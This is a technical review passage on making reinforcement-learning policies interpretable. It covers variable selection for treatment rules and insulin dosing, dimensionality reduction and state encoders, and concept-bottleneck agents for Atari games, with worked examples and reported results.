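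Penalised estimators select the variables and fit the treatment rule together, whereas a ranking of variables still leaves the doctor without a rule. In *Variable selection for optimal treatment decision*, Lu, Zhang and Zeng (2013) proposed an early estimator of this kind for a single decision and argued that the selection makes the rule easier to interpret. In *High-dimensional A-learning for optimal dynamic treatment regimes*, Shi and colleagues (2018) extended the approach to several stages and to data with far more variables than patients.

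Bian, Moodie and colleagues (2021), in *Variable Selection in Regression-based Estimation of Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, split the expected outcome into two parts. One is the outcome without treatment, f(x). The other is the effect of treatment, which they call the blip function:

γ(x, a) = a · (ψ₀ + ψ₁x₁ + … + ψ_px_p),

where a is 1 for treatment and 0 for standard care. The best rule is to treat when the expression in brackets is positive. The rule does not depend on f at all, so a purely predictive variable such as the job belongs in f and not in the rule. An L1 penalty applies to both parts, but a variable can enter the blip function only if it is also in f, because leaving it out of f could bias its weight in the rule.

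Each patient also receives a weight of |a − p|, where p is the estimated probability that a similar patient gets the treatment. If p is 0.9, a treated patient has a weight of 0.1 and an untreated one has a weight of 0.9, which compensates for the shortage of untreated patients. The estimates approach the correct values as the data grow if the blip function has the right form and either f or the model of p is right.

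With several stages, the program fits the rule for the last stage first and works backwards. Suppose a patient improved by 6 points but, according to the fitted second-stage rule, would have improved by 2 more with a different second treatment. The program then uses 8 as the outcome when it fits the first-stage rule, so a poor second treatment doesn't count against the first.

In one simulation, with 500 patients and ten variables, only x₁ affected which treatment was better. With a correct model of p and an incorrect model of f, the method always selected x₁ for the rule, and it wrongly selected each of x₃ to x₁₀ in only 2% to 4% of the repetitions. But in 53% of the repetitions it also wrongly selected x₂, which strongly predicted the outcome and influenced which treatment patients received but did not affect which treatment was better for them.

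Another simulation had 400 variables and 200 patients. The method missed the one relevant variable in 0.3% of repetitions and selected 0.2% of the irrelevant ones, but its rule chose the wrong treatment for 12.8% of test patients. Re-estimating the selected variables' weights without the penalty reduced this error rate to 9.9%. A rule can therefore use the right variables and still choose the wrong treatment for some patients, because inaccurate weights misplace the boundary between treatments.

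Bian and colleagues then analysed two stages of STAR\*D, a randomised trial of successive treatments for major depression. At each stage the choice was between a selective serotonin reuptake inhibitor (SSRI), a common type of antidepressant, and another treatment. The candidate variables for the rule were symptom severity, its rate of change, the patient's preference and, at the second stage, the earlier treatment. The researchers also added 5, 10 or 20 variables of pure noise.

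Their method selected no variables at either stage, so it recommended an SSRI for everyone at first and a non-SSRI for everyone afterwards. The variables that Shi and colleagues' method selected changed with the amount of noise. With five noise variables, it selected all of them at the second stage and 40% of them at the first. Two earlier analyses of the trial had found no significant variables at the second stage but had found that patient preference mattered at the first.

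Selecting no variables gives the simplest possible rule, but the trial may just have been too small to detect a real difference between patients. Bian and colleagues acknowledge that their method is based on prediction and may therefore underestimate prescriptive variables, which is the problem Gunter, Zhu and Murphy set out to solve.

### Confidence intervals for the weights of a policy

Gao and colleagues apply the penalty directly to a policy, which uses the same rule at every stage. It gives the treatment with probability

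1 / (1 + e^(−g/τ)), where g = θ₀ + θ₁x₁ + … + θ_dx_d.

The constant τ determines how close the policy's treatment probabilities are to 0 or 1 for a given g. With τ = 0.2, the value used in the simulations, g = 0.2 means a 73% chance of treatment and g = 0.6 means 95%. The program searches for the weights that maximize estimated total reward minus an L1 penalty. In the invented trial, a nonzero weight on the patient's job could only make the policy worse, because no patient's best treatment depends on it.

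To estimate the reward, the program gives more weight to recorded patients whose treatments match those the policy would choose. If a patient's recorded treatment had probability 0.5 in the study and has probability 0.9 under the policy, the program multiplies that patient's weight by 1.8. After twelve such steps the weight would be about 1,160, so a few patients could dominate the estimate. Gao and colleagues reduce this problem by dividing the weights by their average at each stage and by using a fitted Q-function to make the estimate less variable.

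They also want to know how certain each θ is. An ordinary confidence interval is unreliable here because the L1 penalty biases the weights. Gao and colleagues therefore correct each weight after the selection:

corrected θ_j = penalised θ_j − (slope / curvature).

The slope measures how the loss (the negative of the estimated reward) still changes with θ_j after adjusting for possible errors in the other weights. The curvature measures how quickly that slope changes. The paper proves that the corrected weight is approximately normally distributed in large samples. In practice, the interval comes from repeating the estimation on resampled data and taking the spread of the results.

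In simulations with 50 features, of which two mattered, these intervals contained the true weight close to 95% of the time once the sample was large enough. Reaching that point took more patients for policies with ten stages than for policies with one. Intervals around the uncorrected weights contained the true weight too rarely, especially with ten stages.

### Twelve measurements for an insulin decision

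Gao and colleagues applied the method to records from six people with type 1 diabetes who took part in an eight-week study. Every five minutes, the policy decides whether to deliver a dose of short-acting insulin. The reward depends on the glucose level five minutes later, and the policy maximises the sum over an hour. It can use twelve measurements, all rescaled so that their weights are comparable. It kept five of them, listed first here, followed by three of the seven it dropped:

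| Measurement | Weight in the policy | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose level | 0.872 | 0.302 to 0.991 |
| Meal | 0.463 | −0.032 to 0.553 |
| Heart rate | 0.102 | −0.196 to 0.171 |
| Skin conductance | 0.084 | −0.194 to 0.547 |
| Reported episode of low glucose | 0.084 | −0.041 to 0.113 |
| Steps | 0 | −0.150 to 0.772 |
| Exercise | 0 | −0.061 to 0.290 |
| Work | 0 | −0.057 to 0.060 |

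The estimated average reward was −2.37, compared with −6.26 for the decisions in the records. The standard error of the first figure was only 0.10, but this probably makes the result look more certain than it is, because the 7,824 one-hour recordings came from only six people and a random split put recordings from the same people in both the training and the test data. The result therefore provides little evidence about other patients. An hour is also a short time for judging insulin, which keeps lowering glucose for several hours.

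The policy is much easier to read than the neural network that used SEEK's three sepsis variables. High glucose and a recent meal make a dose more likely, as a doctor would expect. Reported low glucose also has a positive weight, which looks alarming because insulin lowers glucose further. Someone who knew only that the variable was selected would probably have guessed a negative weight. Gao and colleagues explain that patients ate a meal in 74 of the 78 reported episodes, so a report usually meant that glucose was about to rise.

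Only the interval for glucose excludes zero, so the data don't establish that the policy needs the other four measurements. The glucose result also needs some caution, because each interval has its own error rate. If none of twelve measurements mattered and their 95% intervals were independent, there would be a 46% chance that at least one interval excluded zero.

The intervals also help in judging the measurements that the policy dropped. The interval for work is narrow and close to zero, so work can have little influence on the best rule of this form. Steps also have a weight of zero, but their interval extends to 0.772, well above the weight of a meal. A doctor could reasonably ignore work when checking the policy, but would need more data before ruling out steps.

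## Compressing the state into a few dimensions

The insulin policy of Gao and colleagues either uses a measurement or ignores it. Dimensionality reduction can instead keep some information from every measurement. Measurements too weak to keep individually can then still contribute, but they no longer appear in the policy's list of inputs.

### A theory of the brain

For this technique, Maes and colleagues cited a neuroscience paper, *Information processing, dimensionality reduction and reinforcement learning in the basal ganglia* (Bar-Gad, Morris and Bergman, 2003). It examines a model in which the basal ganglia compress signals from the cortex under the guidance of reward. The anatomy makes compression plausible because, according to *Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction*, tens of millions of cortical neurons send signals to populations in the basal ganglia that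 are 10 to 10,000 times smaller.

The model combines two learning rules. A Hebbian rule strengthens the connection between a cortical neuron and a receiving neuron when both are active together, so the receiving neuron comes to respond to a common pattern of cortical activity. An anti-Hebbian rule makes receiving neurons inhibit each other more strongly when they are active together, so they tend to respond to different patterns. Dopamine signals reward and influences which patterns the compression keeps. According to *Computational models of basal-ganglia pathway functions*, the compressed signal still allows an approximate reconstruction of the original. The model predicts that neurons become less correlated on the way from the cortex to the globus pallidus, a later stage of the pathway, which is consistent with recordings.

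Only other parts of the brain have to use the compressed signal, and neither rule favours patterns that a person could describe, but such patterns can still occur. *Evolutionarily conserved mechanisms for the selection and maintenance of behavioural activity* reports that in rats exploring a cage, some output neurons of the basal ganglia encode the animal's x or y coordinate. Neurons in the striatum, where cortical signals arrive, encode position and behaviour at the same time.

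### Principal component analysis ignores the task

The standard statistical method, principal component analysis (PCA), makes no use of reward. It finds the direction in which the recorded states vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. If C is the covariance matrix of the states, these directions are the vectors t that satisfy

C t = λ t,

where λ is the variance along t. Users often keep just enough components to reach a chosen share of the total variance, such as 99%.

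A variable can have a high variance without mattering to the policy. In the sailing problem, the best policy needs only the wind, which has a variance of 1. If the noise in the water temperature has a variance of 19, the temperature's variance settles at 19/(1 − 0.9²) = 100. If progress is left out, the first principal component is the water temperature alone. It keeps 100/101, or 99.01%, of the variance, so a user who wanted 99% would keep only this component. A policy with only this input makes zero progress on average.

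The result also depends on units. Recording the wind in units ten times smaller multiplies its variance by 100, which makes it equal to the temperature's variance even though the sailing task is the same. Dividing every variable by its standard deviation is the usual remedy, but this favours the quantity measured by the most variables. If the state includes ten thermometers that always give the same reading, the first component is proportional to their average and has a variance of 10, compared with 1 for the wind.

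### Compression guided by returns

Parisi, Ramstedt and Peters, in *Goal-Driven Dimensionality Reduction for Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent's results influence the components. Their algorithm gives each recorded step the weight

d = exp(δ/η), where δ = r + (average V(s′)) − V(s).

Here δ measures how much better the step turned out than expected from the value of its starting state, and η controls how strongly the weights favour good steps. The algorithm multiplies each state by its weight, runs PCA on the results, and fits a new policy with the same weights. It then records new episodes with that policy and repeats the procedure.

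Suppose that in the sailing problem the agent receives its progress as an immediate reward, and each step has the weight exp(a·x₂). The weighting then raises the ratio of wind variance to temperature variance from 1:100 to 5:100. Temperature is irrelevant but remains the first component, because the criterion is still variance. It now accounts for only 95% of the variance, however, so a 99% threshold also keeps the wind.

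Parisi and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated game of tetherball, in which a robot has to hit a ball hanging from a pole without letting its opponent unwind it. At the start of each turn, the robot receives 20 variables, including its joint positions, its paddle's position, and the ball's position and speed. It then sets 24 parameters of its movement. All the reductions that used PCA had to keep 99% of the variance.

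| Reduction | Inputs left | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Return-weighted PCA, repeated during learning | 8 on average | Returned the ball 85% of the time |
| Plain PCA, repeated during learning | 8 on average | Returned the ball 75% of the time |
| Plain PCA, once beforehand on 10,000 samples | 18 | Did not help |
| Selection by conditional mutual information | 13 | Failed |

Some of this compression loses no information, since the joint positions already determine where the paddle is. The two best methods both gave the policy about eight inputs, but one set contained more of what the robot needed. Parisi and colleagues do not describe what any of these inputs measures.

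Their other test shows why it helps to repeat the reduction. An agent had to collect a coin and take it to a goal through a gap in a moving wall. Its state was an image of 21 × 21 pixels. PCA on 500,000 samples from the untrained agent produced a very poor policy, because that agent mostly bumped into things and seldom reached the situations that matter. Repeating PCA as the agent improved worked far better, and the return weights improved the result further. Because the axes keep changing until training ends, any interpretation of them has to wait until then.

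A weighted variance also does not directly measure how a variable and an action combine, although the product a·x₂ determines the boat's progress. *Regularized Contextual Policy Search via Mutual Information* criticises existing reductions for ignoring interactions between features. Its method learns a reward model that is locally quadratic in the situation and the policy's parameters, so the model can include products of the two.

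### Compressing movements instead of states

Robots with many joints pose a similar problem on the action side. Luck, Neumann and colleagues (2014), in *Latent Space Policy Search for Robotics*, have the robot explore with the actions

a = W(Zᵀφ) + Mφ + Eφ,

where φ is a list of features, M holds the policy's weights, and E is ordinary random noise in every joint. The term Zᵀφ is random noise with only a few dimensions, which the matrix W spreads over all the joints. One column of W might bend the hip, knee and ankle together, for example. The robot therefore tries out coordinated movements, and the algorithm adjusts W according to the rewards.

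A simulated NAO, a small humanoid robot with 25 joints, learned to stand on one leg after 100 trials. A policy learned in 600 trials raised the other leg higher. On a simulated arm with 12 links, four or five latent dimensions worked best. Fewer dimensions kept the arm from exploring enough movements, and more reduced the benefit of compression. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar optimum for the number of state features. Agents learned fastest when the state abstraction behind their skills had three features, and did worse with four, possibly because they had more distinct states to learn about.

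Luck and colleagues' compression does not make the policy shorter. The latent noise averages out to zero, so the finished policy is Mφ. M has one weight for each combination of joint and feature, which comes to 380 weights for an arm with 20 links and 19 features. The matrix W could still help a reader see which joints tend to move together.

### Encoders

A neural network can compress the state in ways that no linear map can. In *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Echchahed and Castro (2025) sort current methods into six classes, mostly by the training objective that shapes the representation, which determines what information the encoder has to keep.

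An autoencoder has to keep whatever allows it to rebuild its input. It combines an encoder φ with a decoder ψ, which tries to recover the observation o from the encoder's output. Its loss is the average of

‖o − ψ(φ(o))‖².

If both networks are linear, minimising this loss finds the same subspace as PCA and has the same weakness. If the coin fills one pixel of the 441-pixel image, an encoder that omits it gets only that pixel wrong. Echchahed and Castro warn that reconstruction can preserve unnecessary details when the relevant features occupy a small part of the observation. In the sepsis study by Ma and colleagues, the policy that used an autoencoder had the worst estimated return.

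Other encoders learn by predicting the next representation from the current one and the action. With a prediction function f, the loss is the average of

‖f(φ(o), a) − φ(o′)‖².

An encoder that outputs the same numbers for every observation makes this loss zero, so training on prediction needs something else to prevent this collapse. Even without collapse, a predictable variable need not be useful, as the water temperature in the sailing problem shows. In *Predictive Projections*, Sprague proposed a linear method that looks for projections in which nearest neighbours give accurate predictions of future states. This criterion could favour keeping the temperature.

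Training the encoder to also predict the reward solves both problems here. The encoder then has to keep progress and wind but not the temperature, for the same reason that working backwards from the reward selects those two variables. However, the encoder returns numbers rather than the list of variable names that selection gives.

An inverse model instead predicts which action led from one observation to the next, so the encoder learns to encode mainly what the agent controls. The encoder can miss things that the agent doesn't control but has to react to. For example, a car's speeds before and after braking are enough to infer that the driver braked, so the encoder could leave out the colour of the traffic light.

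### Distances between situations

Bisimulation encoders use the reward and the transitions to decide how far apart two states should be. The distance between states s and u is

d(s, u) = max over a of [ |R(s, a) − R(u, a)| + γ · W_d(P(·|s, a), P(·|u, a)) ].

R is the expected reward and P is the distribution of the next state. W_d, the Wasserstein distance, is the least average distance over which one would have to move the probability in one distribution to turn it into the other. Because d appears on both sides, a program starts with a rough d and applies the formula repeatedly until it stops changing. The encoder then learns to reproduce these distances by minimising the average of

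(‖φ(s) − φ(u)‖ − d(s, u))².

For the sailing problem with γ = 0.95, the formula settles at

d = |difference in progress| + 0.95 · |difference in wind|.

Water temperature has no effect on the bisimulation distance. Winds of 1 and −1 are equally valuable to a good sailor, but the distance between them is 1.9 because the same sail setting has opposite effects. Bisimulation therefore avoids the error that came from fitting features to values in the corridor with two exits. The optimal values of two states also never differ by more than the distance between them. Merging states at distance zero belongs to the most conservative of the five levels of abstraction, which is why progress remains part of the state.

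These properties hold for the exact distance. The Wasserstein distance takes a lot of computation, so practical methods approximate it, which can weaken the guarantees. Echchahed and Castro also describe failures when rewards are rare. An agent that has not yet found a reward has no evidence that any two situations differ, so its encoder may map them all to nearly the same point.

### Reading a compressed policy

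Once the state is compressed to two dimensions, a program can draw the policy as a map, like the one Ernst and colleagues drew for the car-on-the-hill problem. The map can show how many regions the policy has and where its action changes, which nobody could see in a state with fifty variables.

A person can usually interpret such a map only by looking at examples. *Dynamic Sparsity* (2025) maps the states of a simulated robot finger that spins an object. It uses t-SNE, which places similar states close together, and shows pictures of the robot beside the map. A reader can follow the robot's path through the map as the finger briefly touches the object and the object then spins freely. The axes of a t-SNE map have no meaning of their own, so the reader needs the pictures to interpret it. Echchahed and Castro describe a related check for encoders, in which a person retrieves the observations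 nearest to a given one and judges whether they show similar situations.

Examples show where a state is on the map but not what would have to change to move it across a boundary. If the policy stops accelerating when the second latent number exceeds 0.4, a person needs to know which changes in the measurements would raise that number above 0.4. With an encoder, those changes may differ from state to state.

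If a linear reduction Ts feeds a policy K(Ts), multiplying the matrices K and T gives a weight for every original variable. The policy in the coin game is linear, so each of its two action coordinates has one weight per pixel. A reader could view these weights as two images and see which parts of the screen push the agent left or right. However, they would have to read 882 weights on the original pixels, so the compression would no longer save them any effort.

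### Combining fewer variables in each axis

Several methods restrict the reduction to keep its axes readable. Sparse versions of PCA force most of the weights in each component to zero. A component with weights on three joint angles is much easier to describe than one that uses all twenty variables, though it may keep less of the variance. Even a sparse component can be hard to interpret, because few people would have a name for 0.8 times the hip angle minus 0.5 times the knee angle.

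Bonetti, Metelli and Restelli (2023), in *Interpretable Linear Dimensionality Reduction based on Bias-Variance Analysis*, divide the variables into groups and replace each group with its unweighted average. Their motivation comes from climate data, with thousands of temperature readings from neighbouring places. There, the average of a group is the average temperature of a region.

Averaging two variables loses any difference between their effects, but leaves one fewer weight to estimate from noisy data. For standardised variables with true weights w₁ and w₂ in a linear prediction, Bonetti and colleagues prove that averaging pays off if the correlation between the variables is at least

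1 − 2σ² / ((n − 1)(w₁ − w₂)²),

where σ² is the variance of the noise and n is the number of observations. Take 500 observations, a noise variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the threshold is 0.989, so the variables should stay separate. With weights of 0.47 and 0.52, the threshold is below zero, so a single average is better.

In the simulations, the program had to estimate these weights. The theory always recommends averaging when the weights are nearly equal, but in that case the program averaged the variables in only 339 of 500 repetitions. The choice had almost no effect on accuracy, as both versions explained about 51% of the variation. It still matters to a reader, because the model might have one input after one sample and two after another.

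Averaging would work well for the two blood pressure readings that troubled the selection methods, because the average uses both and has an obvious name. But the correlation test does not check whether an average is meaningful. Heart rate and body temperature both rise in a fever, but no doctor uses their average. Bonetti and colleagues say that averaging preserves interpretability only if the combination is meaningful, so a person has to decide which variables may share a group. Their analysis also concerns ordinary prediction, not policies. *Nonlinear Feature Aggregation* (2023) extends the analysis to nonlinear transformations and combinations, which can fit more kinds of data but are less simple than an average.

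### Axes from physics and from sparse effects

Another option is to choose the dimensions in advance from knowledge of the physics. For a simulated walker, *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration* (2025) replaces the full state in one part of the model with forward speed, torso height and how upright the torso is. These quantities are easy to understand, but they describe what a reward may depend on. The policy also needs the joint angles to control the legs, so these three quantities could not be its only inputs.

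Disentanglement methods try to find such axes without being given them. Each axis should respond to one factor, so that changing an object's colour, for example, does not change the value on the axis for the arm's position. The β-VAE, a well-known method, is an autoencoder with an added penalty that pushes the latent numbers towards independent normal distributions. Independence alone does not determine the axes. If x and y are independent and both standard normal, so are (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2, and we could not tell from any amount of such data which pair a person would prefer.

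The effects of actions can help determine which axes to use for the compressed state. *Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (2022) limits the number of links through which actions and earlier latent variables may influence the next ones. For example, if one action moves a robot east and another moves it north, using east and north as axes requires two links, because each action affects only one axis. Diagonal axes require four, since each action affects both, so a limit of two links rules them out. Some factors can still remain mixed, and the limit can't separate two quantities that always act together.

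The choice of distance in a bisimulation encoder can have a similar effect. Rotating a map does not change Euclidean distances, so an encoder that uses them could mix progress and wind in both axes. If the encoder instead sums the absolute differences along each axis, a two-dimensional map can reproduce the sailing distances exactly only with progress on one axis and wind on the other. Echchahed and Castro likewise note that this distance favours a few distinct features, while the Euclidean one spreads information across all features. Few real tasks are likely to have distances that separate so neatly.

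*Dynamic Sparsity* casts some doubt on fixed limits for robots. It measures how many entries are zero in the Jacobian, the table of how strongly each variable affects each variable at the next step. In the finger task, the table has few zeros while the finger is pushing the object and many while the object spins freely. A single set of links has to include the finger's effect on the object at all times, even though that effect exists only during contact.

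Testing whether an encoder has found the right axes is also difficult. Echchahed and Castro describe a disentanglement score that uses pairs of observations sharing one factor and tests whether a linear classifier can identify that factor from the differences between their representations. This requires knowing the true factors, which are often unknown outside a simulator. The comparison table in their survey lists interpretability as an advantage of only one of the six classes of methods, attention-based methods, which highlight relevant parts of an image. A person can look at the highlighted part directly but has to work out what a latent axis measures.

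## Objects and named concepts as inputs to policies that see images

Unnamed inputs are hard to avoid with images, because the original state variables are pixels, which have no useful meaning either. An Atari screen has 160 × 210 pixels, so a policy that sees one screen receives at least 33,600 numbers. In the table-tennis game Pong, a pixel may show the ball at one moment and the background at the next. A selection method would have to keep every pixel the ball can cross, and a list of thousands of pixels explains very little about the policy.

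Researchers therefore often split the policy into two stages:

π(s) = f(g(s)).

The function g, usually a neural network, turns the image s into a short list of named quantities, such as the height of the ball or whether a door is open. These quantities are concepts, meaning features that people can describe in words. The list is called a concept bottleneck because the function f chooses the action from it alone. A person may not understand how g works but can usually compare its output with the image.

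### From a picture to a list of objects

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents called SCoBots for nine Atari games, which are among the most common test problems in reinforcement learning. Their design has four steps:

1. An extractor lists the objects on the screen, with properties such as type, size, colour, and current and previous position.
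2. A fixed set of functions computes relations from these properties, such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one.
3. A person can prune the list by removing objects, properties or relations that the game doesn't require.
4. A decision tree picks the action. It learns by imitating a small neural network that has already learned to play from the same list.

In a skiing game, for example, the tree steers right in one situation because the horizontal distance from the skier to the left flag is more than 15 pixels.

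Relations between objects help a decision tree more than a neural network. To follow the ball in Pong, an agent has to know whether the ball is above or below its paddle. A tree can check this with one comparison to zero if the vertical distance between them is an input. If it has only the two heights, it needs many splits to approximate the same rule. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the relations, the trees did worse on six of the nine games, but the neural networks did clearly worse on only one, because a network can compute a difference itself.

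These are average scores over three training runs. "Guided" agents had a pruned list and, in some games, extra rewards.

| Game | SCoBots | Guided SCoBots | Pixel agent | Pixel agent, older game version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,080 | 5,043 | 2,127 | 10,433 |
| Bowling | 107 | 137 | 102 | 51 |
| Boxing | 97 | 69 | 90 | 100 |
| Freeway | 32.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 | 33.6 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 | 13,297 |
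| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 | 20.9 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 | 1,262 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 | −22,983 |
| Tennis | 2.4 | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 |

The first three columns of scores come from a newer version of the games, which randomly repeats the agent's previous action. In that version, SCoBots without guidance did about as well as the pixel agents or better. The pixel agents scored far higher on Asterix and Kangaroo in the older version, for which there are no SCoBot scores, so the comparison may depend on the version. On Skiing, the guided agent also received rewards for approaching the flags and for speed, so its large improvement isn't due to the inputs alone.

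Pruning inputs by hand can be harmful because it may remove information that the agent was using well. When Delfosse and colleagues removed inputs in Boxing, including the fighters' previous positions and speeds, the score fell from 97 to 69.

The extractor in these experiments read the objects from the console's memory rather than from the screen, which is almost error-free. To imitate a real detector, Delfosse and colleagues hid objects 5% of the time and shifted positions at random, typically by about 3 pixels. Neural agents that used the object list still learned comparable policies on every game except Kangaroo. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024) describes a related system that replaces the memory reader with components that learn to find objects without labels.

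Even a perfect extractor can supply only the objects and concepts it was designed to extract. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, the agent must navigate a maze, but Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that their objects and relations do not cover mazes.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

The decision tree for Pong unexpectedly showed that, without pruning, the agent moved mainly according to the vertical distance between its own paddle and its opponent's, and largely ignored the ball. This works because the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball with a short delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle was 0.996.

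Pixel agents seem to have learned a similar shortcut, but importance maps, the usual way to explain their decisions, did not reveal it. These maps highlight the parts of an image that affect a decision, and they marked both paddles and the ball, as one would expect of a sensible player. Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent's paddle invisible while it continued to play, and both the pixel agents and the SCoBots dropped to the level of random play. This drop alone doesn't prove that the pixel agents were following the paddle, since a screen with only one paddle is also unfamiliar to them. The SCoBot's tree, however, shows directly which distance the agent was using.

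To correct this, Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects and retrained the agent. It scored 17.5, compared with 17.2 before, and could now also play against the invisible opponent. The pixel agents had no separate input for the opponent's paddle to remove.

An automatic selection method might not have helped, because the paddle's height is almost as informative as the ball's. Someone who knows the rules of Pong can tell which of the two should matter, but only if the inputs have names. This is good evidence that named inputs can help people find a mistake that isn't apparent from high scores, though the people who found this one were experts examining their own system.

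### Learning the coordinates from the image

*End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Textual Explanations* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents INSIGHT, a system that starts from pixels. INSIGHT records about 10,000 frames of play by trained agents. General-purpose vision models outline and track the objects in these frames, which gives each object's position and size. A smaller network then learns to predict these positions and sizes from the image.

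The policy consists of short formulas over the predicted coordinates. These formulas would be difficult to train by trial and error, so a neural policy plays the game and the formulas are trained to imitate it. The neural policy uses the perception network's hidden layers and isn't limited to coordinates. The rewards also continue to adjust the perception network during training.

INSIGHT scored about as well as a comparable neural agent, or better, on all nine Atari games that Luo and colleagues tested. It scored 20.9 on Pong, compared with the neural agent's 20.4, and 16,979 on Q*bert, compared with 17,879. On Breakout it scored 410, compared with 260, but the neural agent's results varied widely and came from only three runs.

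A neural policy that learned directly from the coordinates did worse than the neural agent on six games. On Space Invaders, this policy scored 718, while INSIGHT's formulas, which also take only coordinates, scored 1,233. The coordinates seem to have been enough to express a good policy but not to learn one. Similarly, in Jong and Stone's example, a variable that the best policy never uses is still needed to learn it.

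The coordinates vary in accuracy. For the objects that the formulas use, the average error was about 1% of the screen in Pong but 15% in Freeway, where the agent has to cross a busy road. The Freeway agent nevertheless scored 32.7, compared with 29.6 for a human player. Either the game requires little precision, or the coordinates contain useful information besides position. Adjusting the perception network with rewards made the relevant coordinates more accurate in all five games that Luo and colleagues compare in detail, which is some evidence against the second possibility.

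In Pong, INSIGHT's choice of action in one example was again more sensitive to the opponent's paddle than to the ball. Two teams found this using different ways of locating objects and different kinds of policy, so it is less likely to be a peculiarity of one system. INSIGHT also uses GPT-4 to explain its formulas in words. In the same example, the explanation was wrong about how the agent's own paddle was moving, so readers still have to check the text against the formula.

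### What it costs to label concepts

Vision models can outline a ball, but a concept such as "the agent can move left" usually needs labelled examples. Earlier concept-based agents required the true concept values for every state they met during training. *LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) puts this requirement at 1 to 15 million labels in its five test tasks, far more than people could provide.

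Their method reduces the number of labels it needs in three ways. It alternates between training g and training f, and collects new labels each time, because a better policy reaches states that the untrained one never reached. It considers only a random 2% or 10% of the states the agent visits, since successive frames are nearly identical. It then trains several copies of the concept detector and requests labels where the copies disagree most. Disagreement is one minus the fraction of copies that make the most common prediction, so if three of five copies predict that a door is open and two that it is closed, the disagreement is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4.

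| Task | Concepts | Labels, earlier method | Labels, LICORICE | Reward | Reward with GPT-4o as labeller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, from images | 4 | 4 million | 500 | 100% | 6% |
| Door and key | 12 | 4 million | 300 | 99% | 83% |
| Moving obstacles | 11 | 1 million | 300 | 99% | 88% |
| Boxing | 8 | 15 million | 3,000 | 100% | 22% |
| Pong | 7 | 10 million | 5,000 | 100% | 13% |

(Rewards are percentages of the reward of an agent trained with the true concept values.)

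A label here covers all the concepts in one state, so 300 labels for the door-and-key task require 3,600 separate answers. A person could feasibly give that many, but the labels in the fourth column came from the games' code or memory, and people would make some mistakes.

GPT-4o made many errors when extracting concepts from images. In the door-and-key task, it was wrong 38% of the time about whether the door was open, while random guessing would be wrong about half the time. In the cart-pole task, it estimated the cart's position and the pole's angle well but estimated their speeds poorly. It rarely gave accurate positions in Boxing or Pong. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may well do better.

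The Pong agent received the full reward even though 24% of its concept values were wrong. These errors could be very small, because each concept had between 88 and 704 possible values and a prediction that was off by one counted as wrong. The seven concepts describe only the ball and the agent's own paddle, so the agent could not have copied the opponent's paddle. A short list of concepts can therefore prevent a shortcut if it leaves out the information the shortcut depends on.

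Some newer systems use foundation models, which are large models with broad training, to reduce the human work further. *GRAIL* (2026) extends a system in which people had to program concepts such as "left" by hand. It uses a language model to write initial definitions, which training then adapts to each game, so a reader may need to check what "left" means afterwards. *CDE* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model to label relevant objects, but its policy doesn't take these noisy labels as inputs. Instead, the policy learns to reconstruct the labels and receives a bonus that steers exploration towards those objects. A robot arm trained this way succeeded in 80% of trials on a real task, but the concepts alone don't determine the policy's actions.

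### Choosing concepts by the decisions they separate

Raman and colleagues automate the choice of which concepts to label, which a person would otherwise have to make. They select at most k concepts from a bank of yes-or-no concepts, such as "the pole's angle is above 0".

Their smallest example has four states in a ring, numbered 1 to 4. The agent can move left, move right or stay. It earns 1 for each step it begins in state 1 or 3, and nothing otherwise. With γ = 0.9, the best policy stays in the odd states, which is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. From an even state it moves to a neighbour, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. If every starting state is equally likely, the average is 9.5. The concept "the number is even" is enough for this policy.

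The other available concept is "the number is divisible by 3", which is true only in state 3. States 1, 2 and 4 now look identical, so the agent has to take the same action in all of them. Its best option is to keep moving in one direction, for example right:

| Starting state | Action | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Stay | 10 |
| 2 | Move to 3 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| 1 | Move to 2 | 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1 |
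| 4 | Move to 1 | 0.9 × 9.1 = 8.19 |

The average is 9.07. The agent errs only in state 1, which it leaves because it cannot distinguish that state from states 2 and 4.

To measure how serious such confusions are, Raman and colleagues define the Q-distance between two states as the largest difference in Q-value for any action:

D(s, s′) = max over a of |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|.

Under the best policy, staying is worth 10 in an odd state and 8.1 in an even one, while moving is worth 9.1 in an odd state and 9 in an even one. The Q-distance is 1.9 between an odd and an even state, and zero between two odd states or two even states. The abstraction error of a set of concepts is the largest Q-distance between any two states that the set does not separate. This error is zero for "even" and 1.9 for "divisible by 3". The loss bound of Abel and colleagues applies to it but is too loose to be useful here.

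Their algorithm, decision-relevant selection (DRS), starts with an ordinary trained policy and estimates of its Q-values. It then chooses at most k concepts to minimise

sum over pairs of states of D(s, s′) · (1 − Y(s, s′)),

where Y is 1 if the selected concepts separate the pair and 0 otherwise. Counting each pair once, the sum is 0 for "even" and 3.8 for "divisible by 3". The chosen concepts must also separate at least a share ρ of the pairs in which the trained policy takes different actions.

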